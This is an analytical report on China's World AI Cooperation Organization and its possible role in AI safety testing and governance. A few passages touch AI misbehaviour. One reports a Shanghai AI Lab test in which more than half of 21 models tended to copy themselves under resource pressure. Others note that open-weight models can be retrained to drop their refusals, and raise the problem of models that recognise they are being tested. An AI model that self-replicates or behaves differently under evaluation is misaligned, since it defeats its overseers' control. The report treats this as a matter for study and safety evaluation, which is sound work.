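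Scholars at Tsinghua University emphasize representation and the common interests of China and the United States. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast episode from the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, presents WAICO as a way to strengthen developing countries' voice in AI governance. It also covers AI safety and practical US-China cooperation under WAICO. The host, Xiao Qian, argued in an article for the center that the two countries were starting to agree on the importance of AI safety. She noted that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and a co-founder of Z.ai, Tang Jie, had publicly discussed safety evaluation, and that Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, had called for urgent action on the risks of more general AI.

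Such a convergence would make a common test standard easier to negotiate, but Xiao's article is about direct talks between the two governments, which are already under way. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). The US government has shown much less interest in international bodies. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by such bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

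Concordia AI has been cautious about WAICO itself. In July 2025 it wrote that the organization "could become a significant part of China’s AI diplomacy", but that too few details were public to judge its impact. After Xi promoted the proposal at APEC that autumn, Concordia AI saw continued commitment from China but still no clear timeline, leadership or structure. It also reported that a Chinese vice foreign minister had told the UN that WAICO could complement the UN's own AI bodies. In neither assessment did Concordia AI predict that WAICO would work on frontier safety. The headlines of its newsletter from May to October 2026 cover loss of control, open models and, in four issues, US-China talks. None mentions WAICO, though headlines are weak evidence of an organization's views.

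### A shared test of an open-weight Chinese model

Suppose WAICO's members wanted to know whether a new open-weight Qwen model was safe enough for their ministries and companies. This would be a comparatively easy case, because testers could download the weights without special access from Alibaba. But the Council would still have to approve the test, find the money and appoint a working group.

The group would also have to decide when to test. Testing after release can help buyers, but it is too late to stop a dangerous model from spreading. Testing earlier would need Alibaba's cooperation, which the WAICO agreement does not appear to require. Future access to open models is also uncertain. An expert writing for DigiChina noted media reports that China might restrict access to them, although in October Concordia AI described new Chinese export controls on AI as "not the end of open weight".

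The testers would then need a common protocol. The World Internet Conference recommends measuring a model's capabilities separately from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The capability measurement matters more for open-weight models, because users can retrain them to stop refusing dangerous requests. The group should therefore test the model as released, and again after trying to remove its safeguards. Concordia AI described a defence, developed by researchers at South China University of Technology, that makes a model worse at following instructions if someone retrains it for harmful purposes. The second round of testing would show whether such a defence works.

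For loss of control, the group could start from a test by Shanghai AI Lab. Its researchers put AI agents in situations that might lead them to copy themselves, such as a sudden rise in workload or a cut in computing resources. They recorded whether each agent identified a need to act, tried to copy itself, succeeded, and checked that the copy had served its purpose. Concordia AI reported in 2025 that more than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The test would have to be made harder for today's models.

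Besides signing on, members could test models in their own languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in Chinese may answer it in Lao, and speakers of Lao are the best people to check. Tests of whether a model would help someone build biological weapons would need much tighter control. A few vetted specialists could run them and give the other members a severity rating without the details.

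WAICO has no known laboratory, so Shanghai AI Lab might do much of the technical work. But outsiders would have reason to doubt a Chinese state-backed laboratory's verdict on a Chinese model, so a team in another country should repeat at least part of the test. If Alibaba helped pay, the group could copy the terms that kept Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek independent.

The last requirement is that members agree on how to use the test results. If members recognized them, a government without a laboratory could use them to decide what to buy. After a bad result, WAICO could alert its contacts, Alibaba could fix the problem in the next version, and governments could restrict the model's use at home. Only governments could impose those restrictions, and just five of the 24 in the World Internet Conference's sample had stable arrangements for controlling deployment. Developers who had already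 built products on the model would need to test those products separately.

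## The view that it is mainly a development and diplomatic body

Chinese officials describe WAICO's future work mostly as training, technology sharing and industrial cooperation. Their published plans for it include no shared model tests or points of contact for incidents. Some analysts conclude that WAICO will mainly help poorer countries develop AI, while others conclude that it will mainly help China shape the rules for AI. Both could be right, but the two roles would affect safety differently.

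### The announced priorities

Three days after the signing, Sun and Zhou (2026), in Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, set out WAICO's three areas of work, citing sources they did not name:

- capacity building, which is the stated priority, through policy exchange, technical cooperation, training and joint research;
- a platform that matches what some members can offer with what others need, along with industrial cooperation and open-source development;
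- support for the UN, including its development goals and its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

Safety is not on the list, though joint research could include it. The report adds that joining will not put "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development. Officials presumably wanted to reassure hesitant governments, but a member could later cite that promise to oppose shared limits on dangerous models.

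The list is also narrower than China's original plan. China Daily's *世界人工智能合作组织 global AI cooperation organization* (2025) gave WAICO's third goal as shared governance that would gradually produce common rules and standards. The 2026 list includes policy consensus and fair global governance, but not standards. But on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission said China would work with others to align strategies, rules and technical standards, according to Yicai's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程* (2026). Six days later, the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun said the focus would be practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to Cao and Sun. Neither official mentions safety in these reports.

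Both sides can cite Xi's speech at WAIC on 17 July, but its new pledges were all about development. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars (an average of 1,000 a year), build AI application centres with six regional groupings, and help 30 countries use MAZU, a weather-warning system. The full text of the speech is in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026). Xi made the pledges on China's behalf and did not assign them to WAICO, so they are better evidence of what China wants to offer than of what WAICO will do.

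But risk was the second of the speech's four main points. Xi called for laws and warning systems to keep AI "always under human control". In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Chinese leaders used to mention safety only in passing or at the end of such speeches. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German think tank on China, pointed to Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks", which might reflect concern about flaws in the models themselves. Arcesati still saw no clear sign that the leadership worries about alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended.

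The chair's statement from the same conference is more specific about frontier AI. Four of its 15 points are about risk. In them, the chair asks leading companies to develop AI prudently and put guardrails on their models, and warns of threats to banks, power grids and telecoms networks. The chair also calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, and for global crisis management in case terrorists or criminal groups misuse AI. In another point, the chair asks countries to recognize one another's standards, including those on safety, according to the Chinese text in People's Daily (*2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明*, 2026).

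WAICO appears in a separate paragraph after those 15 points, with the aim of narrowing the AI divide by helping Global South countries innovate, use AI and govern it. The paragraph gives WAICO none of the tasks in the four points on risk. The drafters had written detailed language on frontier models but applied none of it to the new organization, which is strong evidence about their priorities in July.

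The founding agreement is the best evidence against this view. Addressing AI risks together is one of its four purposes, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarized the treaty as guiding AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". WAICO's announced work has not included safety so far, but priorities listed in a news report don't change the treaty, and the Council could choose different ones once it meets.

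### Development and influence over rules

Veronika Blablová makes the simplest case that WAICO is about development. Writing for CEIAS, she argues that it looks mostly like a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that it may be wrong to start by reading it mainly as a norm-setting body. She expects norms to spread more through Chinese infrastructure and open models than through documents. If so, a safety standard from WAICO's Council would matter less than the safeguards that Chinese developers build into their models.

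Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, also found a body centred on development. They scored 15 AI governance institutions and documents on how strongly each emphasized certain principles. Each principle got 0, 0.5 or 1, and five of them went into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

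WAICO and a statement by BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, both scored +2, at the top of the range. The UN's new AI bodies scored 0 and the international network of AI safety institutes scored −1. Only WAICO and China's own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which is a declaration rather than an organization, combined a high score with membership open to every state.

The index is a poor measure of how much weight WAICO gives to safety, because it combines safety with rights. The first three principles can add up to at most 3, so WAICO could score +2 with up to one point on rights and safety together. It could have received full marks for safety and none for rights.

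The study also predates the founding agreement. In June it gave WAICO one point out of five for institutional structure, but the treaty has since provided a charter, voting rules, a defined membership and, on paper, a secretariat. The study correctly predicted that most members would be developing countries and that joining would carry no political conditions. Its third prediction was that few members would also belong to the Western-led Global Partnership on AI, but Brazil and Serbia belong to both.

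Guey and colleagues think WAICO is most likely to become "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a position and then take it to larger forums. Arindrajit Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, expects much the same in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, but sees WAICO as a means of Chinese influence. Basu predicts that China will use it to build consensus and then coordinate positions at the UN. Basu thinks training and technology exports increase China's material power, while diplomacy helps to legitimize its state-centred approach to AI. A Chinese model might, for example, censor material about the right to protest wherever a customer runs it.

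Basu also gives a reason to doubt that this will work. A decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on cyberspace did not persuade developing countries to fully adopt the two governments' view of it. In May, Basu wrote that these countries had not backed China's new AI institutions either. That is now out of date, since 38 countries have signed the treaty, but it places few obligations on them.

Several other analysts stress influence. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to move the Global South onto Chinese AI technology. Schaefer notes that China's earlier technology governance organizations have had little success, and wants to see a broader range of countries join before believing that WAICO is gaining ground. Lea Thome, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, sees WAICO as part of a Chinese bid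 for global leadership but says little is known about the organization yet. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by India's World, quotes Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, who describes China's approach as "selective shaping". On this account, China concentrates on areas where it has an advantage, such as technical standards, capacity building and coalitions of developing countries.

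In the Asia Society report, Alvin Wang Graylin thinks that China's intent is competitive but that WAICO's substance complements the UN's efforts. He thinks China wants WAICO to set standards and make countries dependent on it before the UN agrees on anything binding. But WAICO's plans for training and access closely match a fund for AI that the UN secretary-general has proposed. Graylin recommends that Western governments take part as observers and help with evaluation standards.

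The development claim has more direct evidence than the influence claim, because it rests on WAICO's announced plans. The influence claim is mostly a forecast because WAICO has not adopted any rules, so analysts base it on China's behaviour elsewhere and its advantages as founder and host.

If WAICO is mainly about development, its members will probably neglect safety and spend their money and staff on other things. An organization built for influence might do more on safety. Lu argues that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China has more reason to show it shares other countries' concerns, especially in markets where it wants people to adopt those models. But Chinese regulators also use "safety" to mean control of political content, so a standard written in Shanghai could combine tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons with tests of whether it produces forbidden speech.

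China, however, has a commercial interest in keeping model weights open. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that China wants open-weight systems to become the global default. Strict limits on releasing weights would slow that down. Schaefer nevertheless expects China to require more testing before release and to tighten the rules on what its companies may publish.

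### Which safety tasks need the missing countries

The United States, Britain, Japan and the EU's member states have not joined WAICO, so China is the only member that is home to leading frontier developers. India's World notes that India is the only founding member of BRICS to stay out. Without the United States, WAICO has no way to make OpenAI, Anthropic or Google open a model to its inspectors. Its members would also struggle to agree on limits for frontier developers, because Beijing is unlikely to accept limits that don't apply to American companies.

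The reply is that a country without a frontier developer can still use frontier models and be harmed when they fail. Many of the models in use are Chinese. In the last week of June 2026, developers on the marketplace OpenRouter used 78 percent more text from Chinese models than from American ones, according to figures in India's World. OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

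Open-weight models make the reply stronger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. A group that includes China and many of its customers could do useful work on these models without the US government.

| Safety task | Does it need the absent countries? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
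| Testing open-weight models after release | No | Anyone can download the weights |
| Checking Chinese models before release | No | It needs the Chinese government and its developers |
| Sharing reports of incidents in member countries | No | Members can see the harm in their own ministries, banks and hospitals |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Partly | Members can check their own suppliers, but a buyer can order from abroad |
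| Testing closed American models before release | Yes | The developers control access |
| Fixing a fault in a closed American model | Yes | Only the developer can change the model |
| Setting and verifying limits for all frontier developers | Yes | A developer outside the agreement could ignore them |

The membership argument is therefore strongest against using WAICO to prevent loss of control in the most advanced systems. These systems first appear in the laboratories of a few mostly American companies, where an accident could happen before any release. The argument is much weaker against using WAICO to reduce misuse of models that are already public. Based on conversations in Shanghai, Graylin expects joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse to be more politically viable than proposals about loss of control.

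### Other venues for frontier safety

A government that wants to work on the tasks WAICO can't do has several other forums. In their bilateral talks, the United States and China, the two countries with the strongest developers, can discuss models that neither would discuss in front of 37 others. In August, Paul Triolo wrote in the Asia Society report that the two governments would meet in September to discuss frontier model guardrails and regulation for the first time. Other countries are not part of these talks, however much they depend on the models.

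The international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States launched in 2024, handles technical testing. Its members include government bodies with their own testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested leading models before release. WAICO has no testers. But China does not belong to the network, which Guey and colleagues classify as a club that admits members by shared values.

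Chinese and Western scientists work together on the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, which followed a meeting in Singapore in May. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee come from Chinese institutions: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Yaqin, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. The contributors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes.

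The document's priorities deal directly with loss of control. They include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to verify oversight when developers use AI to supervise other AI. For open-weight models, the document recommends deliberately retraining a model to cause harm before release, to find out the worst a user could do with it. WAICO has published nothing comparable. However, the contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers, and the document describes itself as scientific, not policy, so no government has to act on it. WAICO's Council could fund some of this research or adopt the resulting tests.

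The UN has the widest membership. General Assembly resolution 79/325 set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes the Dialogue as a platform within the UN. The panel gives governments an independent source of scientific advice, which WAICO lacks. According to Graylin, most of the non-government groups that sent submissions to the Dialogue ranked safety first, while governments ranked capacity building first. WAICO's emphasis on development therefore reflects a common preference among governments, and moving the work to the UN would not by itself make safety the top priority.

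Graylin also found support in Shanghai for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the UN. Several people raised the idea without prompting. Some people who want a serious international evaluation system may therefore be looking to the UN for it rather than to WAICO.

The newest proposal came from Britain on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). The compact is closer to frontier safety than anything in WAICO's announced plans, but so far it is only a proposal.

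The G20 would bring in the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan, which WAICO lacks. Its members can still agree on some technology questions. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that on 2 September ministers from the group, including China's, issued a consensus statement that covered pro-innovation policy and workforce development. Agreeing to disclose accidents or admit independent inspectors would be much harder. Five WAICO signatories are also in the G20: China, Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa. If WAICO becomes a caucus, they could use it to prepare a common position on the compact, either to support its safety rules or to weaken them.
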